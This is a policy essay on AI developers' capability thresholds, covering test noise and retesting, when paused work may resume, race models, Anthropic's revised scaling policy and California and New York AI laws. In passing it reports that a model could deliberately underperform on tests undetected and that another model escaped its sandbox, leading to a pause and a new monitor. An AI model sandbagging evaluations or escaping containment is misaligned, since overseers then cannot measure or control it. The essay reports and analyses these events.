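In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Producing a report is much easier than pausing, so the company could do it without settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

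By April the tests had become even less informative, because Mythos Preview scored so well on many of the most concrete ones that they could no longer measure how capable it was. Anthropic had to rely more on trends in performance, which it called noisy and backward-looking, and on reports from employees who had used the model, which it called inherently subjective. It also disclosed that late in the process it had found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model.

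For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic found it "hard to be confident" whether Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold, so it applied its filters, as it had with Opus 4. For new weapons, it had somewhat better evidence that the model fell short. It asked people with biology PhDs to construct catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. Every plan had critical flaws, whereas leading experts could consistently produce largely feasible ones. But someone still had to decide how serious a flaw must be to count, and how much the next model's plans could improve before the conclusion changed.

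### How retesting can hide a crossing

Even an objective test with a clear threshold can put a model on the wrong side of it. Suppose the threshold is 60 on the scale from earlier sections, a model's true capability is 62, and test results are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 5. The threshold is then 0.4 standard deviations below the true value, so a single test will score the model below 60 about 34% of the time.

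If the developer runs three independent tests and relies on the lowest, the chance of a reading below 60 rises to about 72%. Each test has a 66% chance of reading 60 or more, so all three do so only about 28% of the time. A safety buffer reduces this problem. The last column of the table shows the effect of starting to act at 52 instead of 60.

| Result the developer relies on | Chance of missing the model if it acts at 60 | Chance if it acts at 52 |
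|---|---|---|
| One test | 34% | 2% |
| Lowest of three | 72% | 7% |
| Highest of three | 4% | Almost 0% |

A developer can end up relying on the lowest result without being dishonest. The team may look for faults in the test only when a model gets an alarming score. Most tests have some, so the team can find one and run the test again. If it stops as soon as it gets a reassuring result, it has up to three chances to clear the model, and the 72% figure applies.

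The simplest protection is to decide how many tests to run before seeing any results, then rely on the highest score. Anthropic did something similar with the automated biology tests for Mythos Preview, reporting the best score from several versions of the model saved during training. This isn't quite the same as the example, because the versions may have differed in their true capability, but it guards against the same error.

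With a buffer, a developer may have to add safeguards that the threshold was never meant to require. A model with a true capability of 55 is below the threshold, but a single test would put it above the buffered cutoff of 52 about 73% of the time, and the developer would then have to add the safeguards. Customers would complain about blocked questions, and the sales team could reasonably object.

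A buffer also works less well against a test that consistently underestimates the model than against one that is only noisy. If poor prompting takes 6 points off every score, the model at 62 will score below 52 about 21% of the time on one test, and the lowest of three scores will be below 52 about half the time. Repeating the test won't reveal the problem, because poor prompting lowers every score. Repetition also wouldn't reveal a model that deliberately did badly. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to.

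Buffers are hard to set because the margin of error in measuring capability is unknown, which is why Anthropic gave up its sixfold buffer. Google's alert thresholds are a more practical kind of buffer. In 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI treated a model as over the threshold if they couldn't rule that out. This rule also works as a buffer, but it sets no numerical limit, so the company decides how much doubt is too much.

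### When can a paused developer resume?

A developer that stops after concluding that its model has crossed a threshold may soon resume if it never specified what would allow it to continue.

OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity until it had specified safeguards that would meet "a Critical standard". In July 2026, shortly before OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, a critic called this requirement circular because OpenAI hadn't published the standard. An internal committee could follow the procedure perfectly, and outsiders would still not know what the safeguards had to achieve.

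OpenAI had just made such a decision about a different model, one designed for long tasks. It had paused internal use after the model got out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. It then built a new monitoring system and tested it by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor, so it restored limited access. It reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. The decision may well have been right, but "considerably more" doesn't specify how many bad actions a monitor must catch before access is restored.

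The same difficulty arose with Astra. OpenAI decided for itself when its protections were good enough to resume the paused work. It hadn't announced a pass mark beforehand, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra's 91.5% refusal rate in cyber jailbreak tests was the required standard or just the model's score.

The critic searched company frameworks and policy research for better criteria and found almost none. Nearly every number specified how capable a model must be before a company acts, rather than how good the safeguards must be before it continues. The main exception was a scale from RAND, a research organisation, with five levels of security for protecting model weights from increasingly capable attackers.

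Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed setting a higher bar for resuming than for pausing. This safety buffer makes a developer less likely to resume after a trivial improvement or a lucky test. Suppose safeguards also get a score from 0 to 100, with the same test error as before, and a developer must pause if they score below 80. If it can resume at a score of 80, safeguards with a true strength of 78 have about a 34% chance of passing a single retest and about a 72% chance of passing at least one of three. If it needs a score of 88 to resume, those chances fall to about 2% and 7%.

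Alaga and Schuett don't settle what would count as adequate for each capability, which is probably the harder part. Anthropic has moved away from specifying controls in advance because it found such lists too rigid. It now recommends that developers make a strong argument that their safeguards are adequate. This allows for better safeguards that nobody has thought of yet, but Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

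A company could keep most of that flexibility and still commit to a result. For example, it could promise not to resume until an outside red team had spent 500 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and let its engineers decide how to meet that standard. If the number turned out to be wrong, the company would have to change it publicly.

### What studies of compliance have measured

Two studies each graded many companies. Neither observed release decisions directly, but they give some idea of how much companies promise and how well outsiders can check those promises.

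In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve AI companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

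The grades cover only the companies' written frameworks, and a company could behave better or worse than its framework. The graders also checked mainly whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the benchmark is demanding for such a young industry. The gap between 18% and 54% is more informative than the low scores, because it consists of commitments that at least one competitor had already made.

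Most companies qualified major steps, like pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate." They tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them, and all scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. When a company doesn't publish a change log, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change is a reasonable correction or a retreat.

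The other study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), examined whether AI companies had kept eight promises they made to the Biden administration, most of them in 2023. The promises covered matters such as red-teaming and security but set no capability thresholds. The researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence from each of the 16 signatories up to the end of 2024. Two people scored every item independently and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

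The average score was 53%. OpenAI got 83% and Apple, which had signed a year later than most, got 13%. The worst results were for protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. (The paper gives the average for this promise as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure is possible with that many zeros.)

A company could score zero without breaking its promise, because the researchers accepted only information that companies had published themselves, and a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. Other scores were too generous. Several companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images because they didn't make models that produce either, and a company could get credit for a good practice even if it also did something that contradicted it.

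The pattern of scores is better evidence of whether promises change behaviour. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming for every risk on the list. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices were already closer to the promises. If so, those companies would have done much of what looks like compliance anyway.

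### A missed deadline for Mythos Preview?

A narrower complaint concerns a rule in Anthropic's policy that seemed specific enough to check. Under version 3.0, when the company "publicly" deployed a model significantly more capable than those covered in its last risk report, it had to publish a discussion of the new model's risks. If it determined that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models, it had 30 days to publish such a discussion.

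Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026. It announced the model and published its risk discussion on 7 April, after some partner companies had been using the model for several weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, an online post, argues that the discussion was late because giving the model to these partners was probably a public deployment. The post is less certain about the 30-day rule, because Anthropic had called the model's risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and it isn't clear whether that counts as significant.

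One reader replied that "publicly deploy" naturally means giving the general public access, which Anthropic hadn't done. On that reading there was no breach. But in the system card, Anthropic cited the rule about releasing a more capable model when explaining why it was publishing the discussion, which suggests that it thought the rule applied. The reader thought this passage might be careless drafting, perhaps left over from when the company planned a general release. Another reader was tired of the defence that Anthropic's commitments were weaker than they sounded, and thought the company should stop making ambiguous ones.

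The complaint is plausible but unproven. The delay lasted only weeks, and the author didn't think it made much difference to the largest risks. Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to the post, though it revised the rule in May. The July version still starts the 30 days when the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, and it sets no deadline for that determination.

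## Does competition cancel the effect?

If a developer sets a strict threshold, tests honestly and holds back a dangerous model, a rival might still release an equally dangerous one a month later. The public would then be no safer, and the cautious developer would have lost revenue. Something similar happened in leveraged lending, where nonbanks made more loans as banks cut back. In AI, the result could be worse than no change, because the least careful companies might end up in the lead.

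### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

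A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins safely, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se*, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it might have won anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

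*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

(If this comes to more than 1, they choose total safety.)

The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with *µ* = 1. At that value, the largest possible advantage in capability is worth as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
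| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, greater enmity, more teams, and more information about rivals' capabilities all make a disaster more likely. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With enmity (*e*) set to 1, a team 0.3 ahead of its nearest rival in capability chooses a safety level of 0.3.

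### Adding a voluntary promise

Armstrong and colleagues didn't include voluntary promises, but adding one is easy. Suppose one team promises to keep its safety level at 0.8, and the other teams believe it and then choose whatever is best for themselves. The next table gives the chance of disaster when *µ* and *e* are both 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

| | No promise | One team promises | Every team promises |
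|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 27% | 20% |
| Five teams | 80% | 75% | 20% |

With two teams, a promise by one improves safety substantially. The rival can cut fewer corners and still win, so it raises its safety level from 0.5 to about 0.69. The team that made the promise wins only 39% of the time, down from 50%, but is still better off because its wins are much less likely to end in disaster.

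With five teams, the other four still race one another, so they raise their safety levels only from 0.2 to about 0.25, and the chance of winning for the team that made the promise falls from 20% to 0.4%. Frontier AI is probably closer to this five-team case, which supports the worry that a threshold mostly takes the company that adopts it out of the race.

Even the two-team result is fragile. Once the rival has become safer, the first team could do better by secretly cutting its own safety level to about 0.61, so the rival needs some way to check that level. The rival also has to fear causing a disaster itself, because if it thinks its AI is harmless, it will take no precautions, whatever the other team promises.

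### What later models add

Later models let outsiders punish unsafe teams. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams race over many rounds. A safe team spends resources on precautions and moves more slowly, while an unsafe team may suffer a disaster that wipes out its own gains. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that outsiders discover a team's unsafe work, in which case nobody adopts its products that round.

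Competition means outsiders must catch unsafe teams more often for reputational pressure to work. If an unsafe team moves twice as fast as a safe rival, for example, it gets two-thirds of the market instead of half. Outsiders would have to catch it more than a quarter of the time to make cutting corners unprofitable, even before counting the cost of precautions and the prize for finishing first.

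Researchers disagree about whether fear of a shared catastrophe would slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that it wouldn't, however large the catastrophe. A developer suffers the same loss whether it or its rival causes the catastrophe, so the loss doesn't affect its decision to go first. This argument is strongest if the developer is sure its rival will go ahead anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that assumption, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race and isn't in a developer's own interest.

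A 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh addresses thresholds more directly. Two firms choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold, and either could cause a disaster that hurts both. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to pace themselves.

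That last result seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found ignorance safer, probably because the teams in their model compete only once and can't respond to each other's restraint. A company that slows down only because its rival does needs evidence that the rival has slowed down. Publishing test results could therefore make a threshold easier to sustain, but it could also show a leader how far it can cut safety and still stay ahead.

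A company's position in the race may also affect how careful it is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human participants, suggests that those who fall behind are the ones who skimp on safety. If real companies behave this way, a threshold that makes a careful company lose its lead could also make it less careful.

### How the worry entered the frameworks

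According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the previous policy promised to reduce the risk from Anthropic's own models to an acceptable level "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". But Karnofsky points out that the policy had always said Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI's framework takes rivals into account through marginal risk, which is the danger that a release adds to what is already available. A marginal-risk clause lets a developer relax its safeguards when a rival has already released a comparable model without those safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework states that its measures will protect society effectively only if other relevant organisations adopt equally strong ones.

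Marginal risk is sensible to measure, because if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, a filter on one more model mostly inconveniences legitimate users. But suppose three companies offer equally capable models without filters. Each could truthfully claim that restoring its own filter would barely reduce the danger, since criminals would use the other two models. All three would leave their filters off, although restoring them together would greatly reduce the danger.

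A developer also has to decide whether a rival's model is comparable. If the rival's model is slightly weaker, or available only in some countries, a second unfiltered model could still help people who had no good alternative. The developer has a commercial reason to overlook such differences.

### The delays that Anthropic still promises

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes the old policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic explained that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would be less able to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

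Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company still promises, for instance, to keep filters against biological weapons at least as strong as those it introduced with Claude Opus 4, but protection from the best-resourced attackers is now only a recommendation for the industry.

An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in response to its competitors:

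| Condition | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | Delay development and deployment as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Anthropic has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay as needed until it meets or exceeds those competitors' overall reduction of risk |
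| Anthropic has "strong evidence" that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | "Make a significant effort" to match it, but "not necessarily delay" |

Under the first condition, Anthropic would act like the leader in the race model, which takes only the precautions its lead allows. The second condition applies only if every relevant competitor is careful. Neither would require a delay if Anthropic had several close rivals and one of them was careless, which is the case people worry about most.

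The first two commitments also apply only to "highly capable" models, a standard that matches Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Since Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview hadn't crossed that threshold, neither commitment would have required it to withhold the model.

### The argument over dropping the pause

Karnofsky's main reason for dropping the commitment was that he didn't think a pause by one company would work. He believes that some companies close behind the leaders would treat it as an opportunity to raise money and recruit staff, and that Anthropic would look deluded. He therefore doesn't consider the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would prefer that both hold back. He also thinks that a company in the lead has more credibility when it proposes that everyone slow down.

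He doesn't rule out ever pausing, but he thinks nobody can specify in advance when a pause would do good, because that depends on the political situation and on whether the evidence of danger would persuade anyone. He also doesn't expect much from the new appendix, because Anthropic often can't tell what its competitors' models or safeguards are like.

Some critics saw the change as a broken promise. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that predictions that it would drop the commitments were often dismissed. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving this impression, but he maintains that the company could always revise the policy.

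An early description of if-then commitments, discussed by a commenter in the online thread *responsible scaling policy v3*, said that companies would delay "if needed". The commenter thought it would be odd to read this as meaning that companies would delay only if everyone else did too, though the same text also warned that responsible companies might keep such commitments while others ignored them. Outsiders could read the text either way, and the stricter reading, that companies would delay whatever their competitors did, made Anthropic look better.

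Another critic thought Anthropic was treating politics as something it couldn't influence. The critic believed a company that gives up a safety measure because of competition should say so loudly in public and call for a general pause. In reply to a similar concern, Karnofsky said the new policy gives regulators the accurate message that companies won't take the most demanding precautions alone.

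Anthropic could have kept the old commitment until a careless rival forced it to change course. Karnofsky rejected this because employees would have had two incompatible plans to work from, and because a last-minute change would have taught other companies that they could scrap a commitment once it became inconvenient. The first reason is fairly persuasive, but the second is weaker because dropping the commitment before any rival forced the change could teach them much the same lesson.

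The race model supports Karnofsky's view that one company's pause would achieve little among many rivals. But by his account, the old policy had already made Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks without requiring a pause, so the race model doesn't show that the commitment was useless.

### Have rivals followed one another?

There is little public evidence that a developer has lowered its safeguards because a rival released a model without them. Such a decision would be easy to miss, though, because a company that weakens a filter to keep customers has no reason to announce it and could give technical reasons if anyone noticed.

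The best recent comparison is from April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity and chose to release it, but kept its own safeguards, adding protections and launching a trusted-access programme.

GPT-5.5 was also a less capable attacker. In a comparison by Anterola and colleagues, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. OpenAI might have withheld a model as capable as Mythos Preview, so the different decisions don't show that OpenAI was less careful.

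Companies also seem to have become more careful at about the same time. Anthropic introduced its strongest biology filters in May 2025, and OpenAI activated its High safeguards for biology in July. OpenAI may have felt pressure to keep up. But it already had its own threshold, and the two companies' models were approaching similar abilities, so both might have acted then anyway.

Karnofsky hopes for this kind of matching. He used to expect companies to compete over the text of their policies. He now thinks it is more likely that committed employees at one company will do something useful and visible, and that other companies will feel pressure to match it. If he is right, a published safeguard report may influence rivals more than a promise to pause does.

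In an essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei announced Anthropic's latest delays, which gave OpenAI another chance to match its rival. OpenAI doesn't appear to have promised an equivalent delay. Lotz reports that Altman and Brockman's essay of the same day proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but these proposals were for everyone. OpenAI's pause in September wasn't an example of matching either, because it followed an accident.

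Competition also limits how long a company is likely to delay a release. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Amodei put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but less than a quarter of a six-month lead over a Chinese one. Companies facing competition may therefore still follow a threshold that requires a few weeks of extra work, but probably not one that requires a year.

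### A common minimum threshold

In the race model, disaster is equally unlikely with two teams or five if every team keeps the same promise. Anterola and colleagues similarly propose that AI companies keep their own frameworks but accept a common minimum threshold and measure it in the same way. A company could then not gain an advantage by choosing a more lenient description of the same danger.

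For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start from their formula for expected harm, which multiplies the number of attempts by the success rate and the harm per success, then scales the result by how openly the developer releases the model.

Their illustrative figures for cyberattacks suggest that a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it through an API. They compare this with the $1 billion in damage at which California's law treats a single incident as catastrophic. Access restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to bring annual harm below that amount.

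These figures are rough guesses. They assume that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, but the true cost could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also ignore how AI helps defenders. Even at the lowest estimate, the added harm would be about $14 billion. Anterola and colleagues are therefore more confident in their conclusion about public access than in any conclusion about how tight the restrictions must be.

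Their lowest cyber threshold requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete the whole 32-step attack within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), regardless of these dollar figures. No model had done so before 2026. Higher thresholds would cover finding vulnerabilities independently and breaking into well-defended targets.

The budget matters because models do better with more computing power, and the gains show no sign so far of levelling off. The number of trials matters too, because a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts on average has about a 60% chance of failing all ten trials. Anterola and colleagues want the threshold to apply only when the lower end of a confidence interval is above zero, so that one lucky run doesn't trigger the safeguards. But with their method, a single success puts the lower end above zero, so a lucky run could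 still trigger them. That may be acceptable for a minimum safety standard.

Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would have crossed this threshold, and Anterola and colleagues use them to illustrate why companies need a common one. The example is less persuasive than it looks because OpenAI was already applying extra safeguards to GPT-5.5, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview even more, even though it had no cyber threshold. A common minimum would probably have mattered more for a third company that planned to release a similar model without protections.

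### Why biology has no number yet

Thresholds are hard to harmonise even in biology, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have one for models that could help people with limited skills or resources cause serious biological harm. Anterola and colleagues could not turn this shared idea into a defensible number.

They divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of completing each one. Existing tests mostly measure the stages where lack of information is the main obstacle. There are no agreed AI tests for preparing or spreading a weapon, which depend much more on physical work and practical skill.

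Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of completing the planning stage from 20% to 80%. If the chance of completing all the other stages is 1 in 10, the chance of a successful attack rises from 2% to 8%. If it is 1 in 10,000, the chance rises from 0.002% to 0.008%. The model quadruples the chance of a successful attack in both cases, but the increase is a thousand times larger in the first. A planning test can't show which case applies.

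Multiplying the probabilities of the stages can also understate the danger, because an attacker may have several ways to complete one of them, such as obtaining the necessary materials. Anterola and colleagues give no values for the number of attempts or the casualties per attack, so they can't calculate expected harm. A company that adopted a precise biology threshold now would be concealing these gaps.

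### The antitrust question

Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they sell. If Anthropic and OpenAI privately agreed to delay their next models by three months, customers could accuse them of colluding, even if both companies sincerely wanted more time for safety work.

Agreeing on a common test is probably less legally risky than agreeing on a common release date. Companies in many industries use shared technical standards, and each developer could still decide when to release a model that met the test's minimum. An agreement not to release models above a certain capability would be harder to defend, because it would directly keep products off the market.

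The conditions in Anthropic's appendix are also hard to apply because Anthropic needs to know how capable its competitors' unreleased models are and how well their safeguards work. If companies exchanged these details directly, they could learn one another's launch plans. An independent auditor could reduce this risk by collecting the evidence privately and reporting only whether each company met the common minimum.

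Legal uncertainty could discourage a company from joining an arrangement it would otherwise accept. It could also give a company that never wanted to slow down a respectable reason to refuse.

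## What changes when law attaches consequences to a voluntary threshold?

A law can bind every developer, including careless rivals that no single company can control. But lawmakers have set almost no capability thresholds themselves. They have mostly attached legal consequences to thresholds and safeguards that developers choose. A statute can punish a company for breaking its own policy, or protect one that meets an approved standard. If no statute settles the matter, a court can decide after an accident whether following the industry's standard was careful enough.

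### Punishing a company for breaking its own policy

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires each company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier safety framework.

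California law requires a developer to comply with its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. If the developer doesn't comply, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general can also sue a developer for making a materially false or misleading statement about its models' catastrophic risks or its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

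These fines are small for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, which takes in $1 million in less than a day. In the earlier example, the bold developer would respect a threshold of 60 only if it stood to lose at least 4 for every 10 it could gain. For a frontier developer, a single fine is far below that. A public finding that the company broke the law would probably hurt more, since customers, investors and future plaintiffs could cite it.

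SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lets the company choose the thresholds, including how capable a model must be before the company adds safeguards, and decide what to do when a model crosses one.

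Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* gives a company 30 days to publish and justify a material change to its framework, so a company could apparently weaken a threshold, release a model under the new wording and explain the change a few weeks later. It would still have to publish a transparency report on the new model no later than the day it deployed it. Anthropic's change to its security standard eight days before Claude Opus 4 would easily have satisfied the 30-day rule, since the company published both the new text and its reasons.

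The act also accepts federal equivalents, but only for its duty to report critical safety incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict. A developer may then follow that document instead of the act's reporting rules, but it breaks California law if it says it will and doesn't. The state could therefore give legal force to nonbinding federal guidance.

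### Does this reward vague or lenient thresholds?

Suppose a company plans not to release any model above 60 on the scale from the earlier example. If it publishes a threshold of 60 and mistakenly releases a model at 62, it has broken its framework and may owe a fine. The same mistake would be legal if the published threshold were 80. The company's lawyers will therefore prefer 80, even if its engineers still plan to stop at 60.

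Vague wording offers similar protection. In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour once the model reached High in cybersecurity. OpenAI disputed this, according to Fortune, calling the wording ambiguous and saying it had meant the requirement to cover only models that could also act autonomously for long periods. OpenAI may well have been right about what it meant, but a company whose policy never mentioned such safeguards could not have faced this accusation.

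Anthropic limited its exposure another way, by publishing a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A company with two documents can limit the enforceable one to commitments it is sure it can meet. This isn't necessarily bad, since a company with a single document might delete its more ambitious goals. The legal document is also broader in one respect, because it covers cyberattacks, which the voluntary policy dropped two months later.

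There is no good evidence yet that SB 53 has made thresholds more lenient overall. Anthropic, Meta and xAI all revised their policies around the time the law took effect, which is consistent with it having that effect. But Holden Karnofsky attributed Anthropic's largest change, dropping its implied promise to pause, mainly to doubts about what a pause by one company would achieve. Lenient wording also exposes a company to criticism, because critics can compare its framework with those of other companies.

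A law could remove most of this incentive by setting a minimum standard that the developer doesn't write. New York's legislature tried to do this with the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. That version would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. "Unreasonable" is vague too, but a court, rather than the developer, would have interpreted it.

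Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban on unreasonably risky models and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Like California's law, it mainly holds developers to their own stated commitments, but it is stricter in some respects. For example, developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while SB 53 usually allows 15 days.

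### The defence that California dropped

A legal safe harbour instead protects developers that meet a standard. An early version of another California bill, SB 813, contained one. The attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If somebody sued over an injury or property damage, and the model had been certified at the time, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. The plaintiff could have overcome the presumption with evidence. The digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show this provision only in the early version.

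The choice of certifier would have mattered a great deal because each certifier would have had to present a plan for dealing with risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and those plans could have differed. Developers would have had a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, and a certifier that needed customers might have made its plan more lenient to attract them.

The governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026 without the defence. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes an audit under an approved standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A developer can tell the jury about its audit, but the jury can still find the developer careless. The act also provides that failing to meet one of the standards doesn't by itself make anyone liable.

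SB 813 is unlikely to affect many releases soon, because developers don't have to hire auditors, which the act calls independent verification organisations, and a state agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria for approving them. To discourage lenient certification, the criteria must bar auditors from accepting payment that depends on their conclusions. CIO Dive reported that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry for AI auditors.

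### Industry standards in negligence cases

The sentence about audits in SB 813 is close to how American courts already treat industry standards. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Other companies' practices are evidence of what is reasonable, but they are rarely conclusive.

The classic case involved two tugs that lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm in 1928. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed weather reports that would have kept them in port. Most tug owners hadn't yet adopted radios, but in 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of these two tugs liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

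A developer would be in a similar position if its model fell below every company's threshold but still helped someone cause a disaster. The developer's lawyers could show that no rival would have held the model back. The plaintiff could answer that the whole industry had set its thresholds too high, and a jury could agree.

This is another reason to be careful with the evidence on doctors, who moved towards national patterns of treatment when the liability standard changed. Courts have traditionally relied heavily on medical custom to decide whether a doctor was negligent. They defer less to custom in most other industries, so following a threshold should reassure an AI company's lawyers less than following an accepted treatment reassures a doctor.

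If a developer breaks its own threshold, a plaintiff can usually present the policy as evidence that the company recognised the danger. But courts generally don't treat a company's internal rules as the legal standard of care, partly because that would punish companies for promising more than the law requires. Negligence law therefore gives companies some reason to write lenient thresholds, but less reason than SB 53 does.

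The need to prove causation may protect developers more than any standard does. After a cyberattack, a developer could argue that the criminal would have succeeded with another company's model, or that the criminal alone was responsible. But under California's AB 316, summarised in *New Laws 2026*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't defend itself by claiming that the AI acted autonomously.

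SB 53 doesn't seem to protect developers much from these lawsuits either. The legislature wrote in the bill's findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" (quoted in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025)). A plaintiff could cite this to argue that the legislature never meant a published framework to replace reasonable care.

### What a developer gains by signing the EU Code of Practice

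The EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

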